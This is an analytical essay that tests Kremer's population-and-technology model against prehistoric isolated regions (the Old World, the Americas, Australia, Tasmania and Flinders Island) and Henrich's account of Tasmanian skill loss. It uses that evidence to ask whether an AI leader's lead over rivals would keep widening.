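# Isolated regions, population and technology: what prehistory suggests about an AI leader's lead

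## What is the finding, and why does it appear in arguments about AI?

At the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between some landmasses. For thousands of years afterwards, the people of the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island off Tasmania's north-east coast, had little or no contact with each other. When European voyages ended this separation, the regions differed enormously in technology, and larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. Flinders Island, the smallest, no longer had any inhabitants.

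In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer read this ranking as evidence for a scale effect, the claim that technology advances faster in larger populations because they have more potential inventors. He studied a million years of human population and did not discuss AI. His reasoning carries over to AI because software can now do some of the work of invention, and its owner can copy it. Some writers expect the company or country with the best AI to end up with the largest research workforce (everyone and everything that produces new technology) and to pull steadily further ahead. Whether prehistory supports that expectation depends on what happened in the five regions and why.

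### How the seas separated the regions

Kremer dates the separation to about 10,000 BC and calls it a natural experiment, meaning a chance event that does what an experimenter would have done. Here the sea divided people into groups of very different sizes and kept the groups apart.

The straits flooded at different times. Diamond (1993), in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, describes the flooding in the south, where the evidence is best. During the ice age the sea stood more than 400 feet below its present level, and Bass Strait, the stormy water between Australia and Tasmania, was a plain. People had walked across it to Tasmania by about 35,000 years ago. The rising sea cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. Flinders Island, which had been a group of hills on the plain, stayed joined to Tasmania until about 8,700 years ago according to Kremer, or about 8,500 according to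 Diamond. The 14 miles of water that then separated the two islands was too far for Tasmanian rafts, which were made of bark or rushes and became waterlogged and sank after about ten miles, even in a calm sea.

Isolation was less complete elsewhere. Dogs reached Australia from Asia around 3,500 years ago, Indonesian fishermen visited its north coast for centuries, and people in the north-east traded with New Guinea along a chain of islands. Kremer writes only that the flooding "nearly eliminated" contact, and he counts sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World because it had some contact across the desert. An isolated region here means a landmass whose people had no, or almost no, technological contact with the other regions until about 1500. Tasmania fits this definition best, and Diamond calls its isolation the longest in human history.

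Kremer adds ancient Britain and Japan as weaker cases. The sea cut Britain off from the continent around 5500 BC, and its people fell behind. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Britain did not have to invent either one, which suggests that the argument depends heavily on regions staying isolated.

### The five regions in about 1500

These are Kremer's figures for the moment just after Columbus.

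| Region | Land area (km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980,000 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38,430,000 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7,690,000 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 6,800 | none | none |

The population numbers are rough. For the Americas and Australia, Kremer relies on a historical atlas whose estimates he says are at the low end of a wide range. Diamond estimates that Australia had at least 300,000 people, and perhaps a million, when Europeans arrived, compared with Kremer's 200,000. Kremer replies that higher estimates would not change the order of the regions.

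That is plainly right at the top of the table, where the gaps are so large. The order at the bottom is less certain than Kremer suggests. If Tasmania had 5,000 people, which is also Diamond's figure, it was nearly three times as densely populated as Australia was by Kremer's estimate. Kremer answers that more than half of Australia is desert while most of Tasmania has reasonable rainfall, so Tasmania probably had fewer people per unit of good land. That may be right, but he does not calculate the adjustment.

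The figures for the area of Flinders Island are also inconsistent. Kremer gives about 680 square kilometres in his text but 0.0068 million, or 6,800, in his table, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. Diamond gives about 700 square miles, or roughly 1,800 square kilometres, which matches neither. None of the three figures comes with a source, and the true area remains unsettled. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, because Flinders is by far the smallest of the five on any of these figures.

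Kremer describes each region's technology but gives no numbers for it. He does not list what the Old World had in 1500, but the ships that reached the other regions are enough to show its lead. For the Americas, he cites agriculture, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztec and Maya. Aboriginal Australians lived by hunting and gathering and had no metal, pottery or bows, but they did have boomerangs, spear-throwers (hand-held levers that make a spear fly faster and farther), ground stone tools, stone blades fixed to handles, bone needles, fire drills and fishing nets.

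As far as Diamond could establish, Tasmanian Aboriginal people had none of the items in that last list when Europeans met them, although on fire-making he reports only what most archaeologists suspect. He counts about two dozen types of object that they did have, including wooden spears, throwing clubs and digging sticks, hand-held stone scrapers, woven baskets, climbing ropes, kelp water buckets, and the rafts. Tasmanians had once used some of the missing tools. Bone tools disappear from Tasmanian sites around 3,500 years ago, and archaeologists still dispute why.

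The most recent traces of Flinders Island's early inhabitants are about 4,700 years old. Diamond estimates that the island could support around 400 people. The population lasted about four thousand years after the sea cut it off, and nobody knows how it ended.

Tasmania's people have living descendants, although British settlers and sealers killed or kidnapped a great many Tasmanians in the nineteenth century. The colony hired a missionary to round up the survivors, and he took about 135 of them to Flinders Island. Diamond reported an estimate of around 4,000 descendants in 1993 and thought the real number might be considerably higher.

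Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with starting population, the four regions with surviving populations would rank in order of land area one time in 24, and all five regions one time in 120, because four regions can be ranked in 24 ways and five in 120. The ranking is therefore decent evidence against pure luck. But it is no evidence against explanations based on other advantages that large landmasses share, and it comes from a single set of five cases that cannot be repeated.

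### Why more land should mean more technology

Kremer gets from land to technology through two assumptions, and neither is specific to islands or ice ages.

Ideas are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Only one hunter can throw a given spear at a time, but every hunter can know how to make one. Inventing the spear takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million copy it, a point Kremer takes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer. In the simplest version of his model, he also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, however many neighbours they have. A region with ten times the people will then produce ten times the inventions, and everyone there can use all of them. If ideas were like food, ten times as many would have to be shared among ten times as many people, and the larger region would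 have no advantage.

The other assumption is the Malthusian response, named after Thomas Malthus. Suppose farmers learn to get more grain out of a field. For a while everyone eats better, so more children survive. The extra people then have to live off the same land, so income per head falls back to where it started, but the population remains larger. Kremer therefore treats population density as a measure of technology, since under this assumption it reflects how much the inhabitants know how to get out of the land.

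Put the two together and they form a loop. More people produce more ideas, and more ideas feed more people. The loop is not peculiar to economics. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a "population-technology-population positive feedback" among human societies, and they add that small isolated groups tend to lose complex technology by chance. On Kremer's account a region that begins with more people goes round the loop faster, so a difference in size at the start grows into a much larger difference in technology by the end. (How much larger depends on his equations, which come in the next section.)

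Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, because population and technology can each increase the other. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, agrees with Kremer's general idea but points out that in a Malthusian world population rises to match technology, wherever the technology came from. Crowded regions would have better tools even if population had no influence on invention. So the Old World's 407 million people in 1500 do not by themselves show that population caused its better technology.

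No census exists from 10,000 BC, so Kremer uses land area to stand in for each region's starting population. This assumes that the regions began with similar technology and with people in proportion to their land. Using area also avoids the circular relationship between population and technology, because inventions did not make any region larger.

### From prehistoric regions to an AI leader

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, discussed the regions in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, when Patel asked why other social animals never reached human intelligence. Shulman replied that apes and monkeys discover tricks, such as fishing for termites with a stick, but do not hold on to them. He then recalled Kremer's paper and went through the regions from Eurasia down to Tasmania. Technology seems to have advanced faster in larger connected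 groups, he said, and very small groups can lose skills faster than they invent new ones. Our ancestors came to gain skills faster than they lost them, and better technology then supported more people and rewarded larger brains.

That argument is about how humans became clever. Patel concluded from it that AI systems, which face no predators while they learn, should keep improving as developers scale them up. Neither man used the regions to show that one AI developer would advance faster than another. Earlier in the interview, Shulman did say that more computing power allows more AI researchers, since an owner with twice as many computers can run two copies of an AI worker on different problems, but he was explaining why AI progress as a whole might speed up.

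In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the accelerating growth of the whole world's output over ten thousand years to the same loop between ideas and people, and suggests that AI systems could take the people's place in it. He takes up the question of a leader in a later essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), where he argues from growth rates. According to Forethought's summary, if growth keeps accelerating for long enough, the leading country could end up producing more than 99% of global output, though only if it tried hard to.

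The argument below is a reconstruction that combines these parts, and none of these writers should be held responsible for the whole. The "leader" is the company or country with the most capable AI, and the "follower" is any rival.

1. The leader has a larger research workforce than the follower, because it can run more AI researchers, or better ones, alongside its human staff.
2. A larger workforce makes discoveries faster, and the whole workforce can use each discovery.
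3. The leader turns those discoveries into a still larger workforce. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and the income from better products buys more chips.
4. The enlarged workforce speeds up discovery again. The follower goes round the same loop from a smaller start, so the leader's lead widens.

The Old World and Tasmania are supposed to show that such a process has happened before. The comparison works only if two conditions hold.

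The research workforce must be accumulable, meaning that those who run it can enlarge it by investing the output it helps produce. Prehistoric populations met this condition through the Malthusian response, but modern ones do not. Davidson explains that from the late nineteenth century, people in the richest economies began to have fewer children as output rose, so more output no longer led to more people. AI might make the workforce accumulable again. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman describes labour changing from a fixed quantity into one that investors can add to for as long as doing so is profitable. He also notes that human population growth could easily keep up when technology took a thousand years to double, but struggles to when it takes twenty. He thinks a population of robots could grow much faster than that.

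The follower must also be isolated from the leader's discoveries. Ideas are nonrival, so a follower who learns of a new idea can use it just as the leader's workforce does. Kremer writes that as long as technology can spread between countries, even after an arbitrarily long delay, his model does not imply that the more populous ones will progress faster. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer. Belgians had not invented most of the technology they used, but they had access to other people's inventions and the skills and institutions to put them to work.

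## How does Kremer's model turn land area into technology, and how well does it fit?

Kremer models the feedback between population and ideas with a few equations, which he uses to predict each region's population density in 1500. Predicting densities is a harder test than predicting the ranking, because a model can rank the regions correctly and still get their densities badly wrong.

### The equations

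He starts with what a region produces:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is total output, which for most of history was mainly food. A is the level of technology, p is the number of people and T is the area of land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much extra workers add to output when land is fixed. Kremer uses about two-thirds, at which doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%, so there is less food per person. If the land doubles too, output doubles.

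Output per person is therefore A/d^(1−α), where d is density, or p/T. The Malthusian response brings income per head back to a subsistence level, written ȳ, and the simple version of the model assumes that this happens at once. Density then settles at

d = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population density in the model depends only on technology, not on land area, so Kremer can use density to measure technology. With α at two-thirds, the exponent on technology is 3, so doubling technology lets the same land support eight times as many people. By the same reasoning, the Old World in 1500 was nearly 190 times as densely populated as Australia but needed technology only about six times as productive.

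Land comes back in through invention:

growth rate of A = g p

Here g is research productivity per person, and p is the total population, regardless of density. So at the same density, a region with ten times the land improves its technology ten times as fast in percentage terms.

In a more general version, the yearly addition to technology is g p^λ A^φ. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research output rises with the workforce, and φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further discovery. The simple model sets both to 1, and other values can lead to very different outcomes.

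Density grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and a region's land does not change. Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)] × p

In Kremer's model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Money at compound interest, by contrast, doubles at regular intervals.

To get from a growth rate to a density in 1500, write c for g/(1−α). The last equation then becomes dp/dt = c p². Dividing by p² and integrating gives 1/p0 − 1/p(t) = c t, where p0 is the starting population and t the number of years. Multiplying by T and solving for density gives

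d(t) = 1/(1/d0 − c t T)

All regions share the same starting density d0, c and t, so they differ only in land area, T. In a small region, c t T stays close to zero and density hardly changes. In a very large one, density rises steeply as c t T approaches 1/d0 and the denominator approaches zero, and it becomes infinite if c t T reaches 1/d0.

Kremer knows that such a curve implies an infinite population by a finite date. He recalls that three electrical engineers fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960 and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. He says that the demographic transition prevents this. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children.

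### Predicted and observed densities

To put numbers into the equation, Kremer makes what he calls "heroic assumptions". He assumes that contact ended everywhere in 10,000 BC, so t is 11,500 years, and that land is equally good in all four inhabited regions. He also assumes that every region started with 0.0307 people per square kilometre, an estimated world population of 4 million divided by the total land area.

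Nobody can observe the remaining parameter, c, directly, so Kremer picks the value that gives the Old World its actual density of 4.85. That value is 0.0335 per billion people, which means a population of one billion would grow by 3.35% a year.

For the Old World, the starting term 1/d0 is 32.54. Multiplying c (0.03348 before rounding) by 11,500 years and by 0.08398 billion square kilometres gives 32.34. Subtracting this from 32.54 leaves about 0.206, and 1 divided by 0.206 is 4.85. The other regions have less land, so the amount subtracted from 32.54 is smaller.

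| Region | c t T | 1/d0 − c t T | Predicted people per km² | Observed people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 32.34 | 0.21 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 14.80 | 17.75 | 0.0564 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 2.96 | 29.58 | 0.0338 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.03 | 32.52 | 0.0308 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The model gets the general relationship between land area and population density right. Australia has more than 100 times Tasmania's land but a density of the same order of magnitude, while the Old World has eleven times Australia's land and more than 150 times its density. Kremer counts this in the model's favour, along with its prediction that Australia and Tasmania would barely rise above their starting density. This is a real success, but the test is loose, because any curve that is flat for small regions and very steep for large ones would fit as well.

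Australia's observed density is below the assumed starting point. Density can only rise in this equation, so the equation cannot produce a fall in Australia's density or the disappearance of the people of Flinders Island. Kremer suggests that Australia started lower, perhaps because its land was poorer or because its isolation began earlier. To allow for decline in a region, he would have to add a rate at which people lose technology, but he considers such losses unimportant for the world as a whole.

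### Why the Old World's match is no test

Kremer chose the model's one unknown number, c, so that the predicted density of the Old World would equal its observed density. Only the other three regions can therefore test the model's predictions.

The fit is also extremely delicate. Here is what happens to the Old World in 1500 when c moves slightly and everything else stays put:

| Change in c | Old World people per km² in 1500 |
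|---|---|
| 10% lower | 0.29 |
| 1% lower | 1.9 |
| none | 4.85 |
| 0.5% higher | 22 |
| 0.64% higher | infinite |

In Kremer's model, population becomes infinite when the product of c, the starting density, the land area and the length of time reaches 1. With Kremer's figures, that product is 0.994 in 1500, so small changes in c have large effects. Lowering c by a tenth removes about 94% of the population, and raising it by two-thirds of one per cent makes the population infinite before 1500. The same changes to any of the other three have much the same effect. Even with c unchanged, the Old World's population becomes infinite in about 1573.

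Nobody knows the population of 10,000 BC this accurately. Kremer mentions estimates of 10 million, two and a half times the figure he uses. For any starting figure, he could choose a c that brings the Old World to 4.85, so reaching 4.85 is not evidence for the model.

The path leading there is a better check, and the model fits it badly. With Kremer's coefficient, the model gives the Old World about 19 million people in AD 1. His own table puts world population at 170 million, and most of those people must have lived in the Old World. To catch up, the calculated population has to grow so quickly that by 1500 it is rising by about 1.4% a year, while the world population in his table grew by about 0.25% a year over the following century.

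### The Americas

The equation's largest error among the regions is for the Americas, where observed density was more than six times the prediction. It predicts about 2.2 million people there, while Kremer's table lists 14 million.

Adjusting c can change the Old World's figure, but not the Americas'. The Americas have 46% as much land as the Old World, so when the Old World's density is about to become infinite, the Americas are still less than half of the way there. Their density at that point is 0.0567, the most they can reach with any c that keeps the Old World's density finite. Matching the observed 0.36 would take a c about twice as large, and the Old World's density would then become infinite in about 4250 BC.

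Kremer offers several reasons for the gap. There may have been more people in 10,000 BC than he assumed. Contact across the Sahara was very limited, so perhaps sub-Saharan Africa should count as a separate region. Regions may also have differed in land quality or in when they were separated. If he starts with 10 million people and treats sub-Saharan Africa separately, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2, a little over half the observed figure.

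Much of this apparent improvement comes from a higher starting population density. With 10 million people spread evenly, every region begins at 0.077 people per square kilometre instead of 0.031. Making only this change, and choosing c again to match the Old World, raises the prediction for the Americas to 0.14, but their population still grows by a factor of only 1.8 over 11,500 years, as before. The same change raises the prediction for Australia to 0.084, more than three times Kremer's observed figure, and for Tasmania to 0.077, slightly above the top of its range.

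Giving Australia poorer land in the model would fix that. But if each region can have its own starting density, the model has more adjustable parameters than regions to test it on.

Kremer also admits that the equations may be wrong. Ideas take time to spread through a region, but the model assumes they reach everyone at once. Farming in the Americas may have belonged to a cluster of inventions that each made the next easier, which amounts to a temporarily high φ. The economist David Romer pointed out that the model could match the Americas with φ above 1 and λ below 1, though growth in modern economies rules out that combination.

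### World population over time

Kremer also tests the same equation on world population from one million BC to 1990. If the population growth rate is proportional to population, plotting one against the other should give a straight line through zero. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, the line would be flat.

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and the fitted line passes close to the origin. Differences in population account for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates give the same general result, as do separate figures for Europe, China and India. Growth in the most recent decades falls below the line, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes.

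The early population estimates are weak because those from before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Later ones draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Still, the acceleration in growth is too large to be a mistake in the estimates. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600.

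This evidence supports the loop but not the value of c needed to fit the regions, 0.0335 per billion people. The slope of the line gives a c of 0.0052, less than a sixth as large. With that value, the Old World on its own would have had a density of 0.036 in 1500, or about 3 million people instead of 407 million.

Kremer gives two reasons for the mismatch. First, the world figures treat humanity as one population sharing its ideas, and a larger population needs a smaller c to reach the same growth rate. Starting from 10 million people and treating the world as a single unit, he gets 0.0085. Second, the regional calculation leaves out luck. A region that happens to make an important discovery early keeps benefiting from it, so chance raises the average outcome, and a smooth curve without chance needs a higher c to reach the same outcome. Both points are reasonable. But the two methods should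 agree on separate regions and they don't, so the line for the whole world cannot replace a test on those regions.

### Technology measured directly

All the numbers so far describe population, and Kremer has no measurements of technology. Population density can be a poor guide to technology. Tasmanians may have lived more densely than mainland Australians, but they had far fewer kinds of tool.

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) did measure ancient technology, to find out whether it predicts the wealth of modern countries. For more than 100 present-day countries, they recorded which technologies people there had in 1000 BC, AD 1 and 1500, leaving out anything that European colonisers brought. They used 12 technologies for the two earlier dates and 24 for 1500, in five sectors: agriculture, transport, communications, industry and warfare.

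The early list includes writing, pottery, pack animals, wheeled vehicles and iron weapons. The list for 1500 adds paper, printing, steel, firearms, the magnetic compass and ships that could cross an ocean. A technology counts if anyone in the country used it, however few people did. Each sector gets a score between 0 and 1, and a country's overall score is the average of the five. Korea in 1000 BC gets 0.6 because it had farming, pottery, metalworking, pack animals and bronze weapons, but no writing, wheeled vehicles or iron weapons.

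These are the average scores by continent:

| Continent | 1000 BC | AD 1 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Asia | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Africa | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Americas | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Oceania | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The three continents of the Old World come out ahead of the Americas at every date, and the Americas ahead of Oceania. So the scores reproduce the upper part of Kremer's ranking. (The fall between AD 1 and 1500 doesn't mean that people lost technology. The list for 1500 is harder.)

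The low scores are much less informative. Comin and colleagues give no separate average for Australia, and none at all for Tasmania or Flinders Island. Their average for Oceania in 1500 covers nine countries, including farming societies such as Fiji and Tonga. Under their rules, a society that grows crops by hand and has nothing else on the list scores 0.13, which is also the highest score in Oceania. Eight countries with that score and one with zero would produce Oceania's average of 0.12. The rules give zero to hunter-gatherers without metal, writing or wheels, so the zero is almost certainly Australia's.

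If so, Australia ranks clearly below the Americas, as Kremer says. But Tasmania would also score zero, and the list doesn't distinguish it from Australia because it omits boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. The list is too coarse for the Americas as well. It leaves out calendars and cities, so the average for the Americas is hardly higher than the score of a Pacific island whose people grew crops by hand.

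Some of the early gap comes from the coding rules. For 1000 BC and AD 1, Comin and colleagues relied on an atlas of prehistoric cultures that leaves out societies with written histories, and they assumed those societies had the most advanced technology of the time. In an earlier version of the work, *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 B.C.?*, Easterly, Comin and Gong (2007) say they gave every country in the Americas a zero for bronze and iron weapons at both dates because people there did not use bronze until shortly before Europeans arrived.

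The earlier version also reports that differences between continents made up 35% of the variation in scores in 1000 BC and 78% in 1500, as one would expect if separated regions were diverging. However, the list of technologies changed between those dates, and many of the new items, such as firearms and printing, had spread widely through Europe and Asia but not to the Americas. Some of the variation was also within the Old World, where Europe scored 0.86 in 1500 and Africa 0.32 despite centuries of contact. This fits poorly with a model in which every idea reaches the whole region immediately. And since no country can score above 1, the scores cannot show whether the ratio between two technology levels kept growing.

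Comin and colleagues tested the effect of population more directly by comparing 98 countries. Among countries with the same technology in AD 1, those with more people at the time had higher scores in 1500. Countries with ten times the population scored about 0.16 higher, which is more than the average score of the Americas. From 1500 to the present, the relationship disappears or reverses, and countries with larger populations in 1500 have somewhat lower incomes today than their technology in 1500 would suggest. Comin and colleagues note that a country may be the wrong unit for this comparison, particularly in modern times, when ideas cross borders easily.

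Their method may exaggerate the earlier result. Where several cultures lived inside one country's modern borders, they scored only the most advanced. A country with more people or more land usually contains more cultures, so its most advanced one will tend to score higher even if population has no effect on invention. They point out this problem, but their checks on it cover land area and present-day income and technology, not the link between population in AD 1 and technology in 1500.

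## What was lost in Tasmania, and does a small population explain it?

In Kremer's equation, a small population improves its technology slowly but never loses any. Tasmanians made bone tools for thousands of years and then stopped. If their small numbers were the reason, population matters in a way his model leaves out, because a group below some minimum size could not keep the skills it had. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) describes how that could happen. Archaeologists disagree about his explanation and about how much Tasmanians lost.

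### What Tasmanians stopped making

Bone and stone can survive in the soil for thousands of years, but wood, bark, skin and fibre usually rot. To learn about objects made of these perishable materials, historians depend on what Europeans wrote after they arrived and on comparisons with mainland Australia.

The best evidence of loss is for bone tools. The oldest found in Tasmania are at least 18,000 years old, and from about 8,000 years ago they became rarer, cruder and less varied. At Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. The most recent bone tools are about 3,500 years old. Colonial observers tried to record everything Tasmanians owned, and none mentioned a bone tool. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects Henrich's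 explanation but treats this loss as certain. It adds that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up.

Fish bones disappear too, but the reason is less clear. They are common in deposits between 8,000 and 5,000 years old, then decline, and are absent everywhere in Tasmania after about 3,800 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that fish had once supplied about 21% of Tasmanians' meat, three times as much as wallabies did. Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were amazed to see them catch fish, were disgusted at the thought of eating it, and refused it when offered. The loss of a skill doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since people who had only forgotten how to fish might still have accepted fish from others.

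Everett Bassett has questioned whether Tasmanians ever fished. The sizes and species of fish in Jones's deposits match what seals eat, so their bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue up to European contact while fish bones do not. He also thinks his argument holds either way, because never fishing on such a coast would be as puzzling as giving it up.

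Beyond bone and fish, most of the case for loss is inference:

- **Clothing.** Colonial accounts describe wallaby skins slung over the shoulders and tied with scraps, with grease or ochre on bare skin. People in southern Australia wore snug cloaks of possum skin. Tasmania's ice-age inhabitants probably had warm clothes too, and wear on old bone tools suggests that people used some of them to make clothing, but no garment survives to confirm it.
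- **Watercraft.** Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them. Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanians' bark canoes seaworthy. The first Tasmanians had walked there, so these craft need not be the remains of anything better.
- **Weapons, nets and handles.** Henrich writes that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" boomerangs, barbed spears and the other mainland equipment they lacked, and the difference matters. Never developing a boomerang fits Kremer's model perfectly well.
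- **Fire.** The claim that Tasmanians could not make fire rests on what colonists saw, or failed to see. A wooden fire drill would leave little for an archaeologist to find. Henrich does not include fire-making in his list of losses.

Not all Tasmanian technology declined. Jones found an unbroken tradition of stone toolmaking in which tools gradually became smaller and finer, and people brought the stone from farther away.

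The people of Flinders Island disappeared more than a thousand years before the last bone tools in Tasmania. No Tasmanian raft could have carried them off the island, so they probably died out there. No one knows whether they had lost any skills by then. A few hundred people could have died out from disease or a run of bad years even if they had kept every skill.

In his 1993 essay, Diamond attributes the Tasmanian losses mainly to isolation. He argues that societies everywhere sometimes drop useful practices, but most can relearn them from neighbours. Some Pacific islanders, for example, made pigs taboo and killed them all, although pigs were their only large domestic animal, and later bought new ones from other islands. Tasmanians had nobody to relearn from and no rival group whose better tools would pressure them to do so. Henrich's account adds a reason why a small group would lose difficult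 skills even if it never gave up a useful practice by mistake.

### Henrich's model

Henrich starts from the observation that copies are usually worse than originals. If everyone who learns to make fishing nets imitates the best netmaker, most learners end up less skilled than that person. A few end up more skilled, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Nets improve over time only if the best learner gains more than the typical learner loses. A larger group has more chances of producing an exceptional learner.

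Henrich models each learner's skill as a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as record floods. The curve's peak is below the skill of the person copied by an amount a, which is large when the skill is hard to copy. The curve's spread is b, which is large when learners' results vary a lot. (Henrich writes α and β for these, but α already stands for something else in Kremer's equations.) N is the number of learners.

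Suppose the present generation's skills peak at m. For a Gumbel distribution, the average and the expected best of N people are

average = m + 0.577b

best = m + b(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded. The next generation copies the best person, so its peak lies a below that person's skill, and its average is again 0.577b above its peak:

next average = m + b(0.577 + ln N) − a + 0.577b

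Subtracting the present average leaves

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss in copying and the second is the gain from having many people to choose from. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which happens at a critical population of

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

Above the critical population, N*, the skill improves from one generation to the next, and below it the skill decays. N* depends only on the ratio a/b. It is about 616 when the ratio is 7 and about 1,670 when the ratio is 8.

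| a/b | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87b | +2.48b |
| 6 | 227 | +2.87b | +1.48b |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87b | +0.48b |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87b | −0.52b |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13b | −1.52b |

The last two columns use Henrich's own illustrative figures for the flooding, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. After the fall, a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from improving to decaying, while a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. Henrich uses this difference to explain how stone tools could become finer even as other skills declined.

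His figure of 1,000 learners comes from Jones's estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He halves that estimate because men and women did different work, and halves it again to leave out children. Excluding older people, who seldom take up new crafts, lowers the figure to 800. The same method applied to Diamond's estimate of 400 people for Flinders Island gives about 100 learners, enough to sustain only skills with a ratio below about 5.2.

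Many children learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled person available. Henrich accounts for this by assuming that learners copy the most skilled person only a fraction p of the time. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of his equation by p, which slows change but leaves the threshold the same.

All the numbers in the table are illustrations, because Henrich had no measurements of a or b for any Tasmanian tool. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them. Until someone does, a modest adjustment to a/b can place almost any lost tool above the line and any surviving tool below it, because raising a/b by one multiplies the critical population by 2.7. The equation also does not predict when people abandon a skill. In the equation, the skill falls by the same amount every generation forever, and Henrich adds separately that people switch to something easier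 to learn.

### Environment, chance or numbers?

Some archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians didn't need the missing tools, because grease protected them from the weather better than clothes did, or because seals and seabirds made fishing a waste of time. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which lies about ten degrees farther south and has similar vegetation and the same cold winds. The Ona and Yahgan people there also lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land animals, but they had bows, barbed spears, nets, bone awls, sewn capes and bark canoes with proper paddles. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools.

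The comparison with Tierra del Fuego is good evidence that elaborate tools can be useful on a cold coast. It is less clear evidence for the effect of population size. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice Tasmania's population, but its people were also in contact with larger groups to the north and shared designs with them. The comparison therefore fits Diamond's explanation about as well as it fits Henrich's.

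Henrich also compares the Tasmanians with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a ranking of 23 foraging peoples by the complexity of their food-getting tools, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for last place. But in that ranking, foragers in the tropics generally had simpler tools than foragers in temperate climates, so the Tiwi might have scored low anyway.

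The anthropologist Dwight Read proposed ecological risk as a better explanation than population size. On his account, people need specialised and reliable equipment where a failed hunt can mean starvation, but can manage with less where food is dependable. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, notes that Read also pointed to small populations with highly complex technology, which should not exist if population size limits complexity. Henrich replied to Read in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006).

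The 2004 model already contains the main defence against such counterexamples. N counts everyone whose work learners can observe, including people in other groups, so a band of 200 with many neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can suggest unrecorded contacts for any small group with good tools. Tasmania is a useful test because the sea limited the pool to, at most, the island's population.

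Some tools could also have disappeared by chance. If only two people in a small group make barbed spears, the design may be lost when they die. Henrich doubts that chance explains Tasmania, because it would remove simple tools as readily as complex ones, and because somebody would have reinvented a bone awl or a fishing spear in more than 3,000 years. In his model, people may reinvent such tools repeatedly, but the improvement fades as the next learners copy it badly. Either this process or a taboo would explain why the tools were absent for thousands of years.

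### Do people copy the best?

R. Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien suspected that the model's results came from assuming a Gumbel distribution, which makes exceptional learners fairly common, and assuming that learners always find the most skilled person. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested both assumptions. Henrich's result largely held with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Smaller populations still sustained only simpler skills, although the population had to fall further to produce the same loss.

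The assumption about whom people copy matters more. Vaesen found that skill did not depend on population size when learners copied whatever was most common. He still defended Henrich's assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person for explaining loss, because a group that loses skills even under that assumption should lose them faster when people choose their teachers badly.

Four years later, Vaesen was more critical. He and his colleagues cite many studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mainly from their parents, and find no reason to assume that any ancient population copied its most skilled members. This makes the model less realistic and also weakens the link between population size and skill. If skill hardly depends on population size, Tasmania's small population cannot explain why its people lost what mainland Australians kept.

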